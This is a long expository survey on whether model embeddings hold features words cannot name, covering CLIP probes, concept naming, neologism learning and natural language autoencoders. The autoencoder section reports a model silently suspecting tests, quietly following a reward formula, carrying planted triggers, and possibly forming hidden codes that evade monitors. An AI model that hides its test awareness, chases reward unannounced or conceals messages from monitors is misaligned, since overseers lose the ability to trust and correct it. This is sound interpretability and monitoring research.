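Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, and g(t) the embedding of text t. A prompt test chooses description t₁ over t₂ if

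f(x)·(g(t₁) − g(t₂)) > 0.

A zero-shot classifier that chooses between two descriptions, t₁ and t₂, is a linear classifier with weights g(t₁) − g(t₂), where g is the text encoder. It can only use directions that the text encoder produces for some pair of descriptions. A linear probe tests whether f(x)·w exceeds a threshold, where f(x) is the image embedding. Training can choose any direction w, so the probe can find information that no available description captures.

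| Linear probe | Text prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The feature is in the embedding and text can reach it |
| Succeeds | Fails | The feature is in the embedding, but this prompt doesn't reach it |
| Fails | Fails | The feature is missing, or a linear classifier can't read it |

(If only the prompt succeeds, the probe probably had too few training examples.)

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, ran both tests on computer-drawn scenes with two coloured shapes. CLIP had to choose between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", and was right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a probe for each shape to predict its colour from the image embedding. The probes were right 96% of the time, even though the test scenes used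 combinations of shape and colour absent from the training scenes.

A fair baseline here is 50%, not the roughly 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, because a probe that could detect which two colours were in the picture, but not which shape had which, could get half the answers right. The researchers checked this by training encoders to recognise colours without linking them to shapes, and probes on those image embeddings reached 66%. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings scored 30 points higher, which is good evidence that CLIP records which colour belongs to which shape. This record is weaker in crowded scenes, where the image probes' accuracy falls to about 60%.

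They also made the information accessible without changing either encoder. They multiplied every text embedding by a matrix trained to distinguish correct captions from ones with the colours swapped. Accuracy on test scenes rose from 58% to 95%. Ordinary training may never align the two encoders this way because a batch rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version. On photographs, the matrix helped less with attributes, raising accuracy from 63% to 69% on one benchmark, and it slightly lowered accuracy at classifying single objects.

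The same may not be true of the CLIP-blind pairs. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, which could be enough for a probe to separate them, but Tong and colleagues didn't train probes to check. They found that models using CLIP as their image encoder struggled with the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Mixing in DINOv2 features improved answers about the pairs, but too large a share of DINOv2 features made the model worse at following instructions. Later methods also raise CLIP's scores on the matching test. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) uses long captions and edited images, *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes the encoder to capture more visual detail, and *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brings CLIP's embeddings closer to DINOv2's. All three retrain CLIP, so they could be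 adding information or making existing information easier to reach.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some fine detail is missing. It describes an image generator that works from an encoder's embeddings of small patches of a photo. When the encoder was DINOv2, the generated images became more realistic as the input photos became sharper. With CLIP, they did not improve significantly, which suggests that CLIP's patch embeddings hold much the same information about a blurred photo as about a sharp one.

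### Rebuilding an embedding from words

If text can reach only part of an image embedding, how much accuracy is left when we keep only the part that words can express? Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. They first subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space. For an image embedding z and a matrix C whose columns are the word embeddings, they find the weights w that minimise

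‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero.

The first term penalises differences between the rebuilt embedding and the original. The second penalises the sum of the weights, so most weights become zero and a typical image needs only a few words. The researchers then classify the rebuilt embedding with the usual text prompts.

| Task | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from 20–35 words | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
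| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% | 4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% | 1 |
| STL10 (objects) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% | 9 |

With 512 words, the rebuilt embeddings matched CLIP's 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet. But CLIP's embedding has only 512 numbers, so 512 words can preserve nearly all of it, whatever the words mean. Long lists of random strings did the same in concept bottleneck models. The results with 20 to 35 words are therefore more informative about vocabulary.

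Although accuracy holds up well, the rebuilt embeddings are not close to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues often got cosine similarity at least as high when they used random vectors instead of words. They think this is because CLIP also encodes "non-semantic" properties, such as camera orientation and lighting. If they are right, CLIP keeps some of the sort of detail that captions omit, and the words fail to rebuild it.

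The accuracy figures don't show whether that leftover part is useful, because all the tasks use categories that have names. Even a named category can be hard to express in this vocabulary. ImageNet contains many animals that one or two common words don't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy improved significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the list. A better test would be to subtract the rebuilt embedding from the original and train a probe on the difference to predict something like the direction of the light.

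### Encoders trained without captions

The other way to see what captions contribute is to train an encoder without them. Until recently the comparison was unfair, because caption-trained models had often learned from up to 100 times more data. Liu and colleagues removed that difference by training CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, with 2 billion images and encoders of one to seven billion parameters. They connected each encoder to a language model and tested it with questions about pictures. The table shows results for their two-billion-parameter encoders.

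| Comparison | Test | Trained with captions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions about text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | Questions that depend on visual detail | 55.0% | 56.4% |
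| Fan and colleagues | Questions about text and charts | 36.1% | 26.8% |

CLIP did much better on birds and cars, where the classes look alike, although we would expect it to do worse if caption training simply discarded fine detail. This is probably because web captions sometimes name the species or the car model, which rewards the encoder for any detail that helps predict the name. Liu and colleagues also tried a different matching loss and a stronger text encoder, but neither improved the results when they connected CLIP to a language model.

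Models can also learn these things without captions. Fan and colleagues trained another image-only encoder on the 1.3% of their images that showed charts, tables or documents. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above CLIP's 36.1%, though they didn't train a CLIP model on the same selection. As the models grew, CLIP's scores levelled off at about three billion parameters, while the image-only encoders kept improving and overtook CLIP on average at five billion.

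Caption-trained encoders still perform very well. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the six highest-ranked combinations of encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP. However, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports that the representations of encoders trained on captions differ from those of encoders trained on class labels in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal.

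Depth is a good test of whether caption training keeps what captions leave out, because people rarely write how far away each part of a scene is. Fan and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate depth from several encoders. The error was 0.49 for their largest image-only model and 0.52 for the caption-trained MetaCLIP. Two older image-only encoders, MAE and I-JEPA, had errors of 0.52 and 0.55, though they were trained on far fewer images. DINOv2 did much better, at 0.34, but it used higher-resolution images. So caption training doesn't remove depth from the embedding, perhaps because distances help predict caption words such as "corridor" or "close-up".

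## Can a feature without a word be given one?

Bhalla and colleagues started with a list of words and rebuilt CLIP's image embeddings from it, so anything the words didn't cover stayed unnamed. Researchers can also find the features inside a model first and then look for names that fit them.

Whether a name succeeds depends on what people want to do with it. If they only need to refer to the same feature twice, a *label* such as "feature 217" will do. A *description* also lets readers tell which new inputs have the feature. A name can also give people *control*, if using it changes the model's behaviour as they expect. Because a name can do one of these jobs and fail at another, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) checks them separately. It audits whether the evidence supports each name and uses interventions to test whether the model uses the feature. It warns that automatically generated names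 can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak.

### Finding features before naming them

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Its encoder turns the activation a into a longer list of scores h, none below zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as â = Σ h_j·p_j, where p_j is the vector for feature j. Training minimises

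‖â − a‖² + λ Σ h_j.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second pushes most of the scores to zero. If training works well, each feature is active only for inputs that have something in common, such as stripes. The list of scores is usually longer than the activation because a network may represent more features than its activations have dimensions. Training uses no labels and doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what the inputs have in common.

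Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large collection of web images. For each feature, they searched 20,000 common English words for the one whose text embedding was closest in direction to the feature's vector, p_j. A linear classifier trained on the feature scores reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe on the original embeddings. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.5% and 70.3%.

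The names did not contribute to what looks like an almost complete recovery of the lost accuracy. The classifier uses only the feature scores, so shuffling all the names would not change its accuracy, and the names need to be tested separately.

Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated each feature, and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the feature's name described it. People found these features more consistent than CLIP's individual neurons, and generally thought their names were more accurate. But features whose vectors were far from any word were less consistent, which suggests that some of them match nothing people recognise. Other features were consistent but had poor names.

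Some of the poor names came from gaps in the word list. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the list, two features that had shared that name became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a famous arch bridge, and Lisbon has a famous suspension bridge. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the features received those names. The method always returns the nearest available word, so it names a feature even when no word in the list fits.

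Rao and colleagues also tested whether people could use the names to control the model. In the training photos, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so a model could learn to rely on the background. When they kept only the features whose names related to birds, accuracy on photos without this pattern rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird features instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were evidently good enough to separate the bird from its background, but that distinction is much coarser than one between two kinds of feather.

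### Filling the gaps in a list

A second approach keeps an existing list of concepts and looks for missing ones. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a small residual channel of unnamed vectors, then converts them into concepts one at a time. Each new vector is trained to improve accuracy while staying close to words from a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The closeness term in the objective is one minus the vector's average similarity to its few closest words. If this term has too much weight, training settles on a nearby word and misses more useful ones. If it has too little, the vector hardly resembles any word, and accuracy is also lower.

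The gain in accuracy varied a lot between subjects. On a collection of fruit photos, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 66.2%, which closed about three quarters of the gap to a linear probe's 73.9%. On the birds, it rose from 59.9% to 62.4%, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to the probe's 72.1%. Shang and colleagues think common words don't capture the subtle differences between bird species well, and suggest using a specialised word bank.

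They checked the names by measuring how similar the vectors were to the words and by looking at examples. One vector that helped separate honeybees from dragonflies was named "nectar". Nectar is hard to see in a photo of a bee, so the vector may be responding to flowers. The model appears to keep the learned vector instead of replacing it with the word's embedding. If so, some of the recovered accuracy may come from information in the vector that the name doesn't capture.

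Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, look for missing concepts in the weights of a finished classifier. They first train an image network so that its features line up with CLIP's. The weights for each class, v_c, are then a vector in the same space as the text embeddings t_i, and users can approximate them with any concepts they like. The leftover is

R_c = v_c − Σ α_i·t_i,

where each α_i is the importance of a concept. If the leftover is large, the method finds the phrase whose embedding is most closely aligned with it, subtracts the best multiple of that embedding and repeats.

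The full classifier identified 83.3% of the birds, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary network of the same kind. The improvement came from using CLIP to guide the training, since the 83.3% includes the leftover weights. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the weights from generated phrases alone, accuracy was 44.1% with 500 phrases, 80.3% with 1,000 and 82.9% with 2,000. But their CLIP model's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so with that many phrases even random strings might have worked.

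For a bird called the yellow-breasted chat, the first missing concepts included "tree" and "melodious song". Unlike a tree, a song can't appear in a picture. Tan and colleagues suggest that the method selects more varied concepts when the embeddings of visual concepts don't match the weights closely enough. A single phrase may also explain very little of the leftover. If its similarity to the leftover is 0.3, subtracting it removes only 0.3², or 9%, of the leftover's squared length. "Melodious song" is therefore better read as a clue about where to look than as the name of a visual feature.

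### Making the model learn from the names

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, test names for features by training a new model to detect the named concepts. They run a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary image network and show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't. Some of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, so GPT-4.1 has to notice finer differences. It proposes a short name, which isn't allowed to be a class name, and then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images. The researchers train a new concept detector on those answers. The final classifier uses only this detector's scores, so a bad name can lower its accuracy.

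They also limit how many concepts each prediction depends on. In the results below, five concepts on average account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Under the same limit, Rao and colleagues' design reached only 46.7% on ImageNet with a similar CLIP network, so its earlier 72.9% must have depended on small contributions from many features.

| Method | Task | Accuracy with the named features | Unrestricted model | What the names do |
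|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | ImageNet | 72.9% | 73.3% | Label features after training |
| Shang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 70.0% | Attract the new vectors |
| Shang and colleagues | Birds | 62.4% | 72.1% | Attract the new vectors |
| Tan and colleagues | Birds, 2,000 phrases | 82.9% | 83.3% | Rebuild the classifier's weights |
| De Santis and colleagues | Birds | 73.7% | 76.7% | Determine the concept labels |
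| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | 72.2% | 76.2% | Determine the concept labels |
| De Santis and colleagues | Skin lesions | 72.8% | 79.4% | Determine the concept labels |

De Santis and colleagues provide the best evidence here that names can support usefully accurate predictions, because they also tested random words in place of the names. When each prediction used three to five concepts, the real names were more accurate. With ten or more, random words did about as well, because leakage made up for their lack of meaning.

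Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the names. When GPT-4.1 marked the images, it had both the name and 25 strongly activating examples, so it could have matched new images to the examples even if the name was vague. On the birds, the detector's scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's answers (0.90, where 0.5 is guessing), but De Santis and colleagues point out that this shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. Some names were doubtful, including a few for moles that referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting that marked the relevant part of each image.

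### Does the name fit?

A stricter test would give a judge only the name and a new image, and ask whether the name applies. *CFM* (2026) does something close to this with GPT-5-mini as the judge, using the ten concepts that a model ranks highest for each photo. Its names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than concepts drawn at random from the same list. The comparison matters because a list full of common objects would often be right by chance.

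But a name can pass this test by being too broad. Suppose a feature is active only for sparrows with a certain feather texture. The name "bird" would be correct for every photo that activates it, but wouldn't identify which birds have the texture. A good test also needs photos that fit the name but don't activate the feature. *AnyBottle* similarly criticises choosing names by CLIP similarity alone, which tends to miss a concept's exact boundaries. It recommends methods that generate or edit images to find out, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. These methods take a lot of computation, so it applies them only to the few dozen features a task needs, and it still advises that a person check the names.

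Another option is to drop the features that are hard to name. *Concepts from Representations* has a language model score each candidate concept and keeps only those that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and don't rely on shortcuts such as the background. This produces a more readable list, but it may discard useful features that have no good description.

### Teaching a language model a new word

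*Neologism learning* creates a new word for a feature. Hewitt and colleagues froze every weight in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, added one word to its vocabulary, and trained only the embedding that represents this word inside the model. The training prompts ended with a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" stands for the new word, and were paired with answers that showed the intended behaviour. Training made those answers more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual ones. The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't use the new word.

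The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, which they call *self-verbalization*. The model had never seen a definition. It answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model condensed its answers into a single instruction. To test this description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this *plug-in evaluation*, and score it by the share of the gap closed:

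(score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

A result of 100% means the model matched the examples it learned from, and a higher figure means it exceeded them.

| Behaviour | New word | Model's long description | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
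| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the new word, even though the model had to infer them from examples. But a description can work well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to produce random words or strings of characters. A judge scored only how wrong the answers were, so nonsense would score well whether or not the training examples were nonsense. Someone who read the description might misunderstand what the word had been trained to mean.

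All seven behaviours also had ordinary English descriptions from the start, which the researchers used to ask a strong model for the training answers. One other concept in the study came closer to having no word: answers that a Gemini model scored as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word for this concept produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. This is good evidence that the word gives control, but it doesn't show a person what makes an answer more probable to Gemini.

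Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against the new word's 69.2%. When they used both new words in one prompt, the 69.2% fell to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, including words they had trained together, so the results may depend on how the words are trained to work together.

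### Machine-only synonyms

Some of the words a model offers as synonyms seem wrong to people but still change its behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. In their first example, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. According to Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers initially took this for a failure. But asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to four. When asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed the ingredients in a terse tone that asking for a single sentence did not produce.

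"Lack" gives people control but is useless as a description, at least until someone tests what it does.

It is harder to say how common such synonyms are. Each new word starts from the embedding of an existing word, and some synonyms seem to come from that word. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and the model listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" among its synonyms. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap, compared with 36% for "exact" and 48% for "precise". Much of this effect may come from the words' ordinary meaning, since a precise answer can easily be a short one. "Unrivaled" closed 25% of the gap for flattery, a less obvious connection, though one can guess at it.

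When Park and colleagues asked their model about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes wrote made-up words, such as "poornessily". They suspect these were attempts to write the new word itself, which the model had never had to produce in training.

### Do people need new words at all?

Hewitt and colleagues argue in a position paper that understanding AI is partly a problem of communication between humans and machines, which have different concepts. A new word lets people refer to a machine's concept without assuming that it matches one of their own. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. If they had called its concept "sentiment_M", the name would have reminded them that the model's version might differ from theirs. People can also combine new words with existing ones, for example to ask for an answer that is short and also good by the model's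 standards.

They add that a useful word must be neither too detailed nor too general. People would hardly ever use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" carries almost no information. Similarly, a complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to understand, while its test scores alone give too little information about how it works.

Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections. One is that larger models will naturally come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another is that a complete map of a model's circuits would explain it without new words. They answer that a full wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm. Some researchers would prefer an exact mechanistic account with no abstraction. Hewitt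 and colleagues reply that there is no obvious level of detail at which to stop, since nobody would explain a model atom by atom.

The most serious objection to new words is that existing language is already enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, although they find existing language clumsy. Their later experiments give the objection some support, because the long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average. The clearest exception was frequent use of "like", where the model's description closed only 32% of the gap. But the model had failed to describe its own word, and English can describe the behaviour in a few words, such as "frequent use of 'like'". The case for new words would be stronger if one of them let people use a concept they had tried and failed to describe.

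### Learning a concept from examples

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concept without a definition comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal state and found positions typical of each one. Four leading grandmasters studied such positions and became better at solving them. All four had won a world championship title of some kind, so the concepts had a good chance of being new even to experts.

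A grandmaster could learn from examples to recognise a kind of position and find the right move without having a word for it, much as a child learns what a chair is before being able to define one. The examples did what a description should do, because people could apply the concept to a chessboard. They might still want a name later to discuss it with other players.

With only four players, it is hard to separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Hewitt and colleagues explain in the position paper that the researchers also looked specifically for teachable concepts. The study therefore doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn. Teaching by example also depends on people being able to see what distinguishes the examples.

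### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from patterns that are invisible to people. Their method starts from *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. They call a useful feature *robust* if it still predicts the answer after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

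average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A *non-robust* feature predicts well on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse it.

To isolate these features, the researchers changed a photo of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, although it still looked like a dog. They labelled it "cat" and did the same for the whole training set. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photos with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the new network reached 63.3% when the false labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

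A second version ruled out the possibility that visible features had helped. It gave every image in a class the same false label, so all the dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the dogs' visible features would therefore call an ordinary dog a cat. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the small changes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

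Later work suggests that these patterns are of several kinds, some easier to explain than others. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with ones that people recognise, so they may be easier to interpret than the altered images suggest. Others are artefacts of data collection. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit quirks in one network's weights and use no predictive feature, so there is no pattern in the data to name.

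*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features themselves if they could recognise them. If so, a better instrument might help more than a new word. Researchers did something similar with the retina when they measured blood vessels and the optic disc and recovered part of the signal that reveals a patient's sex.

In a more troubling example, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, scoring between 0.91 and 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Medical experts can't do this by looking at the images. The obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and the pattern of diseases scored 0.61. The researchers also couldn't trace the ability to one part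 of the body or one level of detail in the image.

In 2024, William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that the way a hospital takes and processes an X-ray influences what networks predict about the patient's race. If some groups of patients are more often X-rayed with particular equipment or settings, a network can pick up on the difference. Radiographers already have words for these settings, so this part of the signal could be named once it was found. But Lotter's results don't fully explain how networks predict race, and he thinks many factors are probably involved.

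As with sex and the retina, the word "race" names what the network predicts, not the pattern it uses, so a doctor can't check an X-ray for that pattern. But researchers can use the race labels in patients' records to train a probe on another medical model and see whether its activations reveal race, even though nobody can describe the signal.

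## What is lost when a model's activations are put into sentences?

A linear probe needs labels, so it is little help to researchers who don't yet know what to look for. They would rather turn the activation into sentences and read them. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a way to do this, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes an activation in English, then tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

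A concept bottleneck makes the model work through words, whereas an NLA only describes the activations of a model, the *target model*, which computes its answer as usual. A feature missing from the description can therefore still determine the answer, but the reader won't see it.

### How the two halves learn

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The *writer* receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a word's embedding. It produces a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in total. The *rebuilder* receives only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation.

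Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*, because a writer that is just a copy of the target model has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. They cut passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises each cut passage by listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the writer to produce the summary from the activation, and the rebuilder to do the reverse.

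After that, training needs no more summaries. For each activation h, the writer produces several descriptions, and the rebuilder turns each description z into a guess ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The rebuilder trains on the same descriptions to reduce the same error. A further penalty limits how far the writer drifts from the way it wrote at the start, but no part of the training rewards a description for being true.

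The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs typically reached 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

### Is the missing 20–40% the part without words?

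It is tempting to read it that way, but the error has several sources. Let E[h|z] be the average of all the activations that would lead the writer to produce description z. This is the best guess that any rebuilder could make from z, and the error splits into two parts:

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² = average of ‖h − E[h|z]‖² + average of ‖E[h|z] − ĥ‖².

The first part is what the description leaves open, which includes plenty that English could express. If the writer omits a city's name for lack of room, the error rises just as it would if the writer omitted a pattern that has no word. The second part comes from the rebuilder's own mistakes. Training was also unfinished, since FVE kept growing roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

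The 60–80% that the rebuilder recovers doesn't measure the nameable part either, because the writer and rebuilder could come to use an odd phrase as a code for a feature with no name, which would raise the FVE. Variance is also a poor guide to importance. A feature could account for 1% of the variance in the activations but decide whether the model answers yes or no. An NLA that recovered everything else would still score 0.99.

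### What the explanations have revealed

The best case for NLAs is that they have revealed things researchers didn't know to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for training examples that could explain this, and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

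Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. It took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of responses counted as aware, even though Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

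Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its beliefs. Measured awareness of being tested rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them the other way. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect something real in the model, but the percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test involving blackmail, the explanations also left out suspicions that the model had written down.

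Another experiment used the explanations to change a model's behaviour. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, ran both versions through the rebuilder, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the activation might hold a belief, a record of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain outputs, since the edit would have the same effect in each case.

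These cases show that an NLA can recover features the model didn't mention, but not that it can recover features with no name, since "Russian", "test" and "reward" are ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a secretly planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find it.

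### False claims

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking anything important by another method.

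It isn't clear whether training increases false claims. In the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training in three families of open models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do. They point to a weakness in the reward. Two descriptions can be compatible with quite different sets of activations and still earn the same reward, as long as the best single guess and its average error are the same. A reward that takes the whole set into account slowed the growth of false claims without making the explanations less useful.

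In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether false details in an explanation make the rebuilt activation worse. Using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, he altered 1,517 specific claims in its explanations one at a time, for instance by replacing a named object with another. Only about 2% of these changes made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. Still, paraphrasing an explanation barely affected the rebuilt activation, while masking its content words ruined it, so the rebuilder seems to depend mainly on the explanation's general meaning.

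Part of the reason is that the activations contained little of the detail. Linear probes trained on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. A writer that is expected to supply details but has only the gist can invent them with almost no loss of reward.

### Codes between the writer and the rebuilder

Because the writer and rebuilder train together, they could develop a private code in which an ordinary sentence carries information unrelated to its meaning. This would be the counterpart of leakage in concept scores. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs did begin producing garbled text while their FVE went up.

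Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by altering the explanations before giving them to the rebuilder. Paraphrasing the text, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points should destroy any information hidden in the exact wording or the order of the paragraphs. All three caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences and rewriting it to be more coherent each caused a large drop, but both also remove ordinary information.

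Codes did appear in a toy setting, where Dingeto filled in templates for short stories and marketplace scenes so that he could check each claim exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the rebuilder came to rely on false wording. When he replaced it with a separately trained rebuilder, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims mattered as much as before. One code used a claim about a part of the text that the target model had not yet read.

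Larger NLAs may differ from one another in this respect. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, swapped the rebuilders of two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's explanations were as useful to Gemma's rebuilder as to Qwen's own. Gemma's explanations were more useful to Gemma's rebuilder than to Qwen's, by about 12 percentage points on the measure described below, but this advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the statements that the rebuilders had to judge.

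### Why a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will understand the explanations correctly. The writer produces text W(h) from activation h, and the rebuilder produces activation R(t) from text t. Let σ be a rule that maps each text to a text and never maps two different texts to the same one, so that a reverse rule σ⁻¹ can undo it. For example, σ could swap "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur.

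Build a new NLA from the old one by changing both halves:

- The new writer applies the swap to whatever the old writer would have written: W′(h) = σ(W(h)).
- The new rebuilder undoes the swap before it reads the text: R′(t) = R(σ⁻¹(t)).

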